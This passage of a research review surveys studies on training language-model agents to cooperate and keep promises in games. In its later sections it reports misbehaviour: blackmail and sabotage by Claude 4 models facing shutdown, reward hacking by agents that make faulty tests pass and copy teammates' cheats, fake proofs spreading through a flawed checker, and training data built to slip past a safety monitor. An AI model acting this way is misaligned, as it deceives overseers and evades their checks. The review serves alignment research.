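If the agent has recently done better than average, *H* is positive, and training reinforces actions that benefit the partner. If it has done worse than average, *H* is negative, and training reinforces actions that harm the partner. For example, suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and defecting has the opposite effect. With *β* and *γ* both set to 1, the update becomes:

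| Agent's action | Recently treated well (*H* = 1) | Recently treated badly (*H* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Defect | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The agent learns to return kindness and to retaliate. The method assumes that partners tend to choose whatever benefits them, so an agent that rewards good treatment will receive more of it. Foerster and colleagues' learning rule also accounts for the partner's reaction, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

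The researchers used Advantage Alignment to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times with different random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated with copies of themselves and with partners who always cooperated. Against a partner who always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games, listing the first-named player's payoff first.

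| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Pairs of trained agents earned much more than pairs of defectors, and a trained agent lost only slightly when paired with a defector. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games, so training did more than instructions alone.

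Piche and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time and repeating the training with three seeds. Setting *β* to zero, which leaves ordinary training, made the agents greedy in every game. The other two parts stabilise learning. The agents sometimes played against stored earlier versions of themselves, and without these their payoff in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about what greedy players get. The method also estimates advantages by comparing games that began with the same random draw, so that agents aren't credited for a lucky draw. Without this step, the payoff in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0.

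Even the complete method is unreliable. Two of the eight seeds produced greedy agents. When the researchers tried the method on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, using the settings they had chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. Better settings might fix this. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a developer can see in a simulation but would rarely have for a real competitor.

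### Reciprocity is not fidelity

In both of the richer games, the trained agents took more than their share from partners that always cooperated. In Split No-Comm they earned 134.0 with such a partner and 109.8 with a copy of themselves. This makes sense for agents that have learned to reciprocate, because they have little reason to hold back when a partner never retaliates.

This is a bad sign for promise-keeping. Once a truster has relied on a promise, it can no longer protect itself in that round, so it is about as exposed as an unconditional cooperator. An agent that keeps its promises does the work anyway, but one that has learned to cooperate only as far as its partner can punish it may do the work in a long relationship and take the 14 from a stranger.

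The formula does give some credit for past kindness, though, and we can calculate how much this would help in a single trust game. Treat the truster's choice as one step and the promiser's as the next. As before, *T* is the probability that the truster relies on the promise and *p* is the probability that the promiser keeps it. Being relied on is better than the promiser's average by (1 − *T*)(9 − 4*p*), and this is the history *H*. Keeping the promise instead of breaking it costs the promiser 4 and gives the truster 10. With *γ* set to 1, the push towards keeping the promise is therefore

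−4 + 10*β*(1 − *T*)(9 − 4*p*).

If trusters rely on half of all promises and the agent keeps half of them, a *β* of 1 makes this push 31, which strongly favours keeping promises. But if trusters always rely on the agent, being trusted is no better than average, so the extra term disappears and the push is the usual −4. For an agent that already keeps nearly all its promises, the push stays positive only if trusters reject more than 8% of them. The training depends on something like gratitude for being trusted, which fades when the agent comes to expect trust.

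This may not matter if trusters notice the decline and become more cautious, since their caution would restore the push to keep promises. The agent would then settle at a high but imperfect rate of promise-keeping, and that rate would depend on trusters continuing to doubt the agent.

### Training on the promise itself

None of the studies described here trains an agent to keep its promises and then tests it under temptations it hasn't met, but their methods could be adapted to do so. In a trust game with messages, for example, a program could subtract 6 from the agent's reward whenever it promised to do the work and then didn't. An agent that had promised nothing would face no penalty, which would separate promise-keeping from general cooperation.

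With a fixed penalty, the agent would still learn to break its promise whenever the gain exceeded the penalty. The designer could avoid this by ensuring that a larger temptation never leads to a larger reward. For example, the training program could give an agent that breaks its promise 1 less than it would have got by keeping it. If keeping the promise paid 10, the agent would receive 9 for breaking it, whether the temptation was 14 or 14,000. The training would also need to vary the stakes widely for the agent to learn that they don't matter.

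Either reward might teach the agent to make fewer or vaguer promises. That would be an improvement if the agent dropped only the promises it would have broken, but an agent that never committed to anything would avoid every penalty and be of little use as a partner. The agent would still have some reason to make promises, because they lead others to trust it more.

Outside a game, it would be hard to recognise a broken commitment. To score an ordinary conversation, a program would have to determine what the agent agreed to do, whether it did it, and whether the other party had released it from the agreement. Another language model could judge this, but training would then reward the agent whenever that model classified a promise as kept, even if the agent had broken it and given a good excuse.

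## Does a trained disposition carry over to new situations?

Training can include only a small sample of the temptations an agent will meet later. An agent that always keeps its promise in a trust game with fixed payoffs may have learned any of three behaviors that earn the same reward in training: choosing the option labelled "work", treating a broken promise as equivalent to a payoff loss of 6, or keeping promises in general.

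They lead to different behaviour only when the situation changes. The table applies to an agent that otherwise aims to get as many points as it can.

| Situation | Habit | Price of 6 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training game | Keeps promise | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| The two labels trade places | Breaks promise | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Breaking the promise gains 7 | Keeps promise | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
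| The agent has promised nothing | Does the work | Takes the 14 | Takes the 14 |

Reinforcement learning agents often pursue unintended goals outside the situations they were trained in. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran over 100 training sequences and tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features as a driver of the agents' behavior there. In a game that consists of a short prompt, the names of the two actions are among the most salient features.

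### The same models in four new games

Tennant and colleagues trained small Gemma models on the prisoner's dilemma, then tested whether the training carried over to four other games. They kept the format of the prompt but changed the payoffs and renamed the actions "action3" and "action4". The models played short games against a partner that moved at random.

In Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. In Chicken, a lone defector does best, but both get nothing if both defect. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. In Defective Coordination, they also need to match, and each gets 4 if both "defect" and 1 if both cooperate.

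The payoffs show how hard each test was. The last two columns give the two players' average combined payoff per round when the partner picks each action half the time.

| Game | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Combined payoff if the model cooperates | Combined payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | −1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
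| Bach or Stravinsky | −3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | −1 | 1 | 4 |

The model trained only on the penalty for betraying a cooperator almost never defected after its partner had cooperated, in any of the games, but it usually defected after its partner had defected. Its choice therefore depended on its partner's last move, even with new payoffs and new names, so it hadn't just learned to cooperate with everyone.

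But Chicken was the only new game in which a player could gain by exploiting a cooperator. In the other three, even a selfish player would cooperate if it expected its partner to do the same. The result is therefore good evidence that the pattern transferred, but much weaker evidence that it would hold in a new situation where exploiting a partner pays.

The model trained on the players' combined payoff almost always cooperated, whatever the game. In Defective Coordination, this produced a combined payoff of about 1 per round, when defecting would have produced 4. The model was trained on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always raises the combined payoff, so learning to cooperate every time was rewarded exactly as much as learning to look for the largest total. Tennant and colleagues also found that this model avoided betrayal just as well as the one trained to avoid it, since an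 agent that never defects can't betray anyone.

Promise-keeping could go wrong in the same way if every promise in training were a promise to cooperate. Some of the promises should therefore be to do something else, such as stay out of a deal.

### What the models had learned about names

Tennant and colleagues also swapped the meanings of the original action names, so that "action1" now meant defecting. The models mostly kept choosing the names they had learned to choose, which made the selfish model look very moral and the models with moral training look worse. This could happen without any change in their aims, because the models still associated each name with its meaning from training, even when the payoffs in the prompt contradicted it.

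The new names were meant to rule this out, but they kept the old order. "Action3" comes before "action4" just as "action1" comes before "action2", and the lower number meant cooperation in both pairs. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have carried over this order. Position in the payoff table also mattered. When the researchers reversed both its rows and its columns, the selfish models cooperated as often as they had previously defected. Smaller rearrangements made little difference. Names with no natural order, assigned afresh in every game, would have made a cleaner test.

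Transfer also weakened as the wording moved away from the training prompt. The models behaved much the same when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. Another version gave no points and defined "action3" as cleaning the house with a flatmate and "action4" as waiting for the flatmate to clean alone. The models' choices there were closer to random but still leaned in the direction of their training. The same happened when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma without stating the payoffs.

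The flatmate version is the closest of these tests to ordinary life, and the training had the least effect there. Gemma2-2b is a very small model, so a larger one might well apply what it learned in the game to the chores. All these results concern cooperation, not commitment-keeping, because no one in the games or the flatmate version had made a promise.

### Why the choice of training game may matter

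*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports transfer to situations that differ more from training. A language model fine-tuned with moral rewards on games consisting only of numbers then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to the games. Because the training text contained no moral language, the model can't have improved by picking up moral phrases from it.

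Repeated public goods games produced the improvement, but two-player games of reciprocity didn't. The complexity of the environment also had to match the model's capability.

One speculative explanation for the difference between the games is that an agent can do well in a two-player game by repeating its partner's last move, without representing anybody's welfare. This strategy doesn't work when there is no previous move to copy. In a public goods game, one player's choice affects several others at once, and there is no single partner to imitate.

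If promises work the same way, the two-player trust game might be a poor way to train a model to keep them, and developers might do better with games in which several parties rely on the same promise. The effect should be treated with some caution, though, because at best about 65 of every 100 harmful actions remained. The measure was also harm, so we can't tell whether the model became any more likely to keep its word.

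### Training on written dilemmas

Another approach is to train on moral problems described in words. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) used 680 two-option dilemmas over which human annotators had disagreed. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 identified which option would be chosen by a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, who judges an act by the character it expresses.

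An and Du then used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters towards one framework at a time. They trained the model on 119 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed and tested it on 50 others. An answer earned 3 points if it matched the framework and lost 1 if it didn't. The model could earn up to 2 more points for using words typical of the framework in its reasoning.

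| Framework | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

An and Du calculate these scores from the share of dilemmas in which the model chose the matching option, using a formula that makes the three scores add up to 1 and magnifies the gaps between them. The published figures imply that the deontological model agreed with deontology at most about 21 percentage points more often than with utilitarianism. Its score peaked halfway through training and then fell. The table reports the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas, so it probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

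The 50 test dilemmas were new to the model, but they came from the same collection as the training dilemmas and had the same format. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that most tests researchers describe as outside the training distribution are similarly close to the training data. It compares them to testing a fork-recognition network on another fork of a similar design, rather than on a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table.

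A disposition to keep promises must also carry over from written dilemmas to situations with something at stake. A model gives up nothing by choosing an option in a written dilemma, whereas the promiser in the trust game gives up 4 by keeping the promise. A model could give the deontologist's answer to every question about promises and still break its promise in the game to get 14.

### Explaining the reasons

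The most useful comparison of training methods is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when given the opportunity. The sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

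| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

Examples of good behaviour alone did surprisingly little, even though every one showed an AI turning down a temptation much like those in the test. Adding the reasons helped far more. The advice data did at least as well with about 1/28 as much text, and it was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it.

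The advantage was even clearer on separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score and direct practice didn't reduce misbehaviour. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had practised on the artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't practised on them. A developer who trained and tested an agent on trust games could likewise mistake a good score for a disposition that carries over, and could no longer use those games to check whether it does.

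In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, only slightly below the rate without training. So the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the switch from acting to advising.

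They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. None of the stories was written to be about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a related method from 2026, Model Spec Midtraining, in which models first learn to understand the document that sets out their intended behaviour. This improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

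An equivalent for promises would be easy to write. Users could ask whether to honour a price they had quoted when a better offer arrives, and the answers could explain why the other party's reliance matters and when changed circumstances are a real excuse. Applying the results to promises is an extrapolation, since Kutasov and colleagues measured sabotage and blackmail rather than promise-keeping or cooperation. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its reward in an environment that encourages it, such as later training that rewards a broken promise with 14 points.

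### A disposition can belong to a character

Some of the good behaviour depended on the AI being called Claude. In a version of the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

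Whether a model keeps its commitments under a new persona could matter a great deal for commercial agents, because companies often give them names and personalities. A buyer might read that a model keeps its promises and then deal with that model when it is playing a hard-nosed procurement assistant. Testers can easily check for a difference by giving the model the same temptation to break a promise under several names and job descriptions.

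Variety in training seems to help. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more elaborate instructions to conversations about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the temptation tests. The additions may have worked by making good behaviour less tied to plain conversation.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Lindsey was describing what usually happens, while *Teaching Claude Why* describes the methods that worked best on one failure after its researchers had tried many versions of the data.

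Persistent searching can find fixes that carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks. Promise-breaking under temptation would first need a benchmark that distinguishes a broken promise from mere selfishness.

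### Bad habits can spread too

Narrow training sometimes has broad effects, and some of the best-known examples are harmful. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of such studies, most of them from 2025. Many trained models on something openly bad, such as writing insecure code. Work on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, found that it could also have broad effects. In one case, the training data consisted of individually harmless biographical facts.

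Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude try to write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. Stories can evidently teach a model bad conduct as well as the good conduct that Kutasov and colleagues wanted to teach.

Bad behaviour appears to spread to new situations more readily than good behaviour, partly because we apply different standards to what counts as spreading. Suppose that training changes an agent's behaviour in a fifth of unfamiliar situations. An agent that always kept its promises would, after being trained to break them, break one in five, which would be alarming. If the developer instead trained an agent that always broke its promises to keep them, it would still break four in five, and the training would look like a failure even though the amount of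 transfer was the same.

None of these studies tested whether small broken promises could spread in this way, so any answer is an inference. A model trained to haggle might learn to promise a quick reply and not send one, because its reward doesn't depend on the reply. If it came to treat its promises as unimportant, it might later tell its employer that it will run a safety check and then skip it. Tennant's selfish model offers weak evidence of such a spread. After learning to exploit cooperators for points, it also exploited them more often than chance in prompts that mentioned a game but offered no points. However, exploiting cooperators in a game is very different from skipping a safety check.

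How far promise-breaking spreads might also depend on how the model interprets the breach. People who betray an ally in Diplomacy don't usually become less reliable at work, because the rules of the game allow betrayal. A model might make the same distinction if its training makes clear that it is playing a game. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of a model to break trivial promises for money, telling half of them that the other side had agreed to a game in which promises don't bind. They would then give every copy ordinary work that involves commitments, along with a control copy trained to take the same money without having promised anything. Only the comparison with the control would show whether any loss of reliability came from breaking promises or from learning to be selfish.

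## What weakens the disposition after training?

Developers usually test an agent alone, in short exchanges, soon after training it. Once in use, the agent may deal with the same partner for months, read other agents' work, reason at length before acting, and go through further training. In some experiments, each of these has made agents less cooperative or more willing to break rules. None of the experiments involved promises, so the evidence on promise-keeping is indirect.

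### Long records of past play

An agent in a long relationship can often see a record of what has happened so far. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how the length of that record affects cooperation at three stages of training: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. It tested seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters at each stage, for a total of 21 models.

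Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas with one another for 200 rounds. The games included a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma, and a trust game with one investor and two trustees. The players were prompted to pursue long-run payoff and informed that there was a 99% chance of another round. They could see the last two rounds in some runs and the last forty in others. The table shows how cooperation changed when players saw forty rounds instead of two, averaged over the six games in which they chose between a cooperative and an uncooperative action.

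| Stage of training | Change in cooperation | Families in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Most of the extra decline was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The further 2.8 points from preference or reward training could be due to chance. The InternLM2 family showed the opposite pattern, falling 7.6 points in the base model and less than 3 points after training.

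Showing an agent a longer record of past rounds can lower cooperation even if the agent responds to defection exactly as before. Suppose two players each defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, and each stops cooperating while it can see any defection. The chance that the record includes a mistake is about 4% if it covers the last two rounds (four choices) and about 55% if it covers the last forty (eighty choices). Once a player stops cooperating, its refusals are also recorded as defections, which makes it harder to start cooperating again.

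An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. Seven models played four games for up to 500 rounds. Longer records of past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations, and cooperation stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when it could see two rounds and 9.5% when it could see eighty. The researchers then kept the record at eighty rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the decline came mainly from the record's content, not its length.

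Self-play is a good way to test how identical agents behave as a group, which matters to a company that runs many copies of one model. But it can't isolate how training changed the individual agent, because each stage of training also changed the agent's partners, and so the record they produced together. If one version of a model retaliates slightly more readily than another, its copies can end up cooperating much less with each other.

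To separate these effects, *CoopShift* also gave different models the same saved records from public goods games. When the prompt stated a 99% chance of another round, showing the record instead of hiding it lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and 22 points after further training. When the prompt described the round as the last, it lowered them by 16 and 12 points. The trained models therefore react to the record itself. But this test left out the base models, so the claim that training strengthens the reaction depends on the self-play results.

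The base models are also a doubtful baseline. In the public goods game, three of the seven contributed at least 98% of the time whatever the payoffs, and a fourth contributed about 48% of the time, which is close to chance. One of the three, SmolLM2, chose the cooperative action about 99% of the time in five different games, but in the Traveler's Dilemma, where cooperating means making a high claim, its claims were close to the minimum. It may simply have favoured a certain label or position. A model whose choices don't depend on the payoffs may not respond much to the record either, so part of the change after training could come from responding more to this information rather than from disloyalty.

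### Other agents that cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up rule-breaking from one another. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The agent's instructions were not to tailor the code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got the faulty test to pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. The experiments therefore measured obedience to a rule rather than cooperation or promise-keeping.

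In the team experiments, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". The rates below come from several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
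| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting cheats reduced cheating, but a third of agents still cheated after a reviewer had rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Warnings from honest teammates worked better before a cheat was approved. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

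Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In new teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. After three rounds, 30% of the remaining agents cheated where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The spread depended heavily on the task, however, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents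 followed the rule.

Models also differed in how susceptible they were to bad examples. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Language models are therefore not inevitably susceptible, although Vaid tested only one model from Anthropic.

An agent may copy a teammate's cheat because it takes the cheat as permission, or because the cheat shows it how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The labels made a large difference, which suggests that permission matters, but most agents also copied cheats that an automated label marked as rejected, so they may have been learning the method. Only permission should matter much for promises, because a promiser in the trust game already knows how to take the 14 and would learn from a bad example only that others do the same. Broken promises might therefore spread less readily than coding tricks,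 but none of these experiments tested that.

Cheating has also spread among agents without a planted cheater. According to tbreak, a technology news site, Google DeepMind researchers set 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Some agents resisted by auditing the fakes, messaging the others and filing complaints.

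### Other agents that cooperate

Good examples might strengthen a disposition, just as bad ones weaken it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, using a ten-player public goods game. The pool tripled before the players split it equally, so a contributor got back only 0.3 of each token it put in. Some groups contained one or two programmed players that always contributed everything, and the other players were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

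In groups without steady cooperators, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. With one steady cooperator they stayed roughly level, and with two they rose slightly. But agents in groups with two also gave less relative to what they expected others to give, so some of the new cooperation was less generous than it looked.

After ten rounds, each agent played once more with nine strangers, remembering only a short summary of its own beliefs. Earlier experience with steady cooperators had no significant effect, except on GPT-4.1 agents whose earlier groups had included two steady cooperators and made every contribution public. Those agents gave about 2 tokens out of 10 more than expected from the other results. The choice of model mattered much more than earlier experience, with Gemini giving generously and GPT-4.1 giving little.

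Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. But in the last game, the agents had lost most of their memories, faced new people and had no future rounds in which cooperating could benefit them, so even an agent that had become somewhat more cooperative might have given less. With only three runs in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest lasting effect. No agent promised to contribute, so the experiment tested cooperation rather than whether agents keep commitments.

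### Does more reasoning make agents less cooperative?

An agent that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that defecting pays. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered immediately, but only 33% when it first worked through fifteen written reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half.

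They then compared standard models with reasoning versions from the same four developers, using 100 trials of each game.

| Standard and reasoning versions | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
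| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it switches reasoning on within one model, while the other pairs may differ in more than reasoning. It also shows by far the smallest effect among the models that cooperated to begin with. The step-by-step test has a different weakness because GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example they included an instruction to "ensure self-interest".

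In groups that played for ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 relied on GPT-4o's contributions and earned more than GPT-4o, which then contributed less and less. So a reasoning agent can weaken cooperation in agents that don't reason, as cheating teammates did in Vaid's experiments.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in public goods games. According to a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, contributions were about 90% for Llama-3.3-70B and about 40% for OpenAI's o1 and o3 series. These models came from different companies, so reasoning is only one possible explanation for the difference.

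Results from 2026 on written reasoning are mixed. *The Memory Curse* found that as the record of past rounds grew, cooperation generally fell less when models did not write out their reasoning. With eighty rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it, but the researchers chose the game with the largest gap for each model. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

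More recent models seem to behave differently from older ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three older models without extended reasoning and three newer reasoning models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. With a generous partner, the older models cooperated about 74% of the time and the newer ones 91%. With a partner that cooperated just enough to keep exploiting them, the newer models cooperated only 18% of the time.

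The newer models also understood the payoffs better. In a "harmony game", where cooperating pays more whatever the partner does, they cooperated every time, while the older models did so only about 60% of the time. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the two generations also differ in size, data and safety training, and the newer models had to explain every choice, while the older ones didn't in the main runs.

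Reasoning may help a model find whatever pays, which would reconcile many of these findings. Keeping its tokens pays in a one-off public goods game, while cooperating most of the time pays over 20 rounds with a generous partner who can retaliate. Llama's collapse in *The Memory Curse* doesn't fit this explanation well, because the players there had a 99% chance of another round and mutual cooperation would have paid.

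The last round, when nobody can retaliate, shows most clearly whether a model values cooperation for its own sake. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, although defecting would have earned it more. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation, and only sometimes with others. Although these models had made no promises, Claude's choice is evidence that an agent can reason at length about its payoffs and still pass up a gain.

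The effect of longer reasoning on promise-keeping should depend on why the agent keeps its promises. If it counts a breach as a loss of 6, breaking a promise to gain 4 is still a net loss however long it reasons. If it keeps promises out of habit, reasoning may replace the habit with a calculation that leaves the promise out. Even an agent that dislikes breaking promises could use longer reasoning to find an excuse, such as a supposed change in circumstances. A good test would vary only how long the model reasons, keeping the model and the promise the same.

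### Training on something else

Training that rewards breaches will push an agent towards them, but most later training has nothing to do with promises. *CoopShift* followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven training stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The table covers five games with forty rounds visible. Its last column shows the estimated fall in cooperation as the payoffs favoured it less.

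| Latest training | Cooperation | Fall as payoffs worsened |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46% | 5 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 12 points |
| Human preferences | 39% | 13 points |
| Following instructions | 53% | 1 point |
| Mathematics | 54% | 7 points |
| Programming | 53% | 13 points |
| Repairing software | 52% | 13 points |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and software repair hardly changed the model's average cooperation, but it seems to have made that cooperation more dependent on the payoffs. This is the change that would matter most for an agent facing a larger temptation, and a developer who tracked only the average would miss it. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one model family and the estimates varied by several points between runs. With only two rounds visible, the fall in cooperation grew only from 3 to 5 points over the same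 three stages.

Narrow training can do much more damage when it causes emergent misalignment. The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned a model on specially written documents, then trained it in coding environments that the company used for its own products. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and then sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

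Three remedies worked in that experiment: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. The added safety training is the closest to mixing in earlier training data. It protected the model's general good behaviour, but the experiment didn't measure promise-keeping.

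It is also unclear how widely the damage occurs. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 2026 attempt to reproduce the experiment with open models. The models reliably learned to cheat but showed only some of the wider misbehaviour.

The trust game gives a rough idea of how much earlier data a developer would need to mix into later training. Suppose the later training rewards a breach with 4 extra points, and the developer adds earlier practice games in which a breach scores *g* points less than keeping the promise. If these games make up a share *f* of the total, the average update favours keeping promises when *fg* > 4(1 − *f*), or *f* > 4/(4 + *g*).

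| Points lost for a breach in practice games (*g*) | Share of practice games needed (*f*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 36 | 10% |

If the rest of the training is neutral about promises, a much smaller share might be enough to correct accidental drift. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't tell the practice games from the others. If they look different, the agent can learn to keep promises in the practice games and break them everywhere else.

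Small amounts of training can also make a model more cooperative. *The Memory Curse* fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning from public goods games that focused on long-term benefits. With eighty rounds visible, the model's cooperation with copies of itself rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it hadn't trained on. Almost all the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned simply to cooperate. Either way, if such a small change can create a tendency, removing it may be just as easy.

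### A changed agent or a changed situation?

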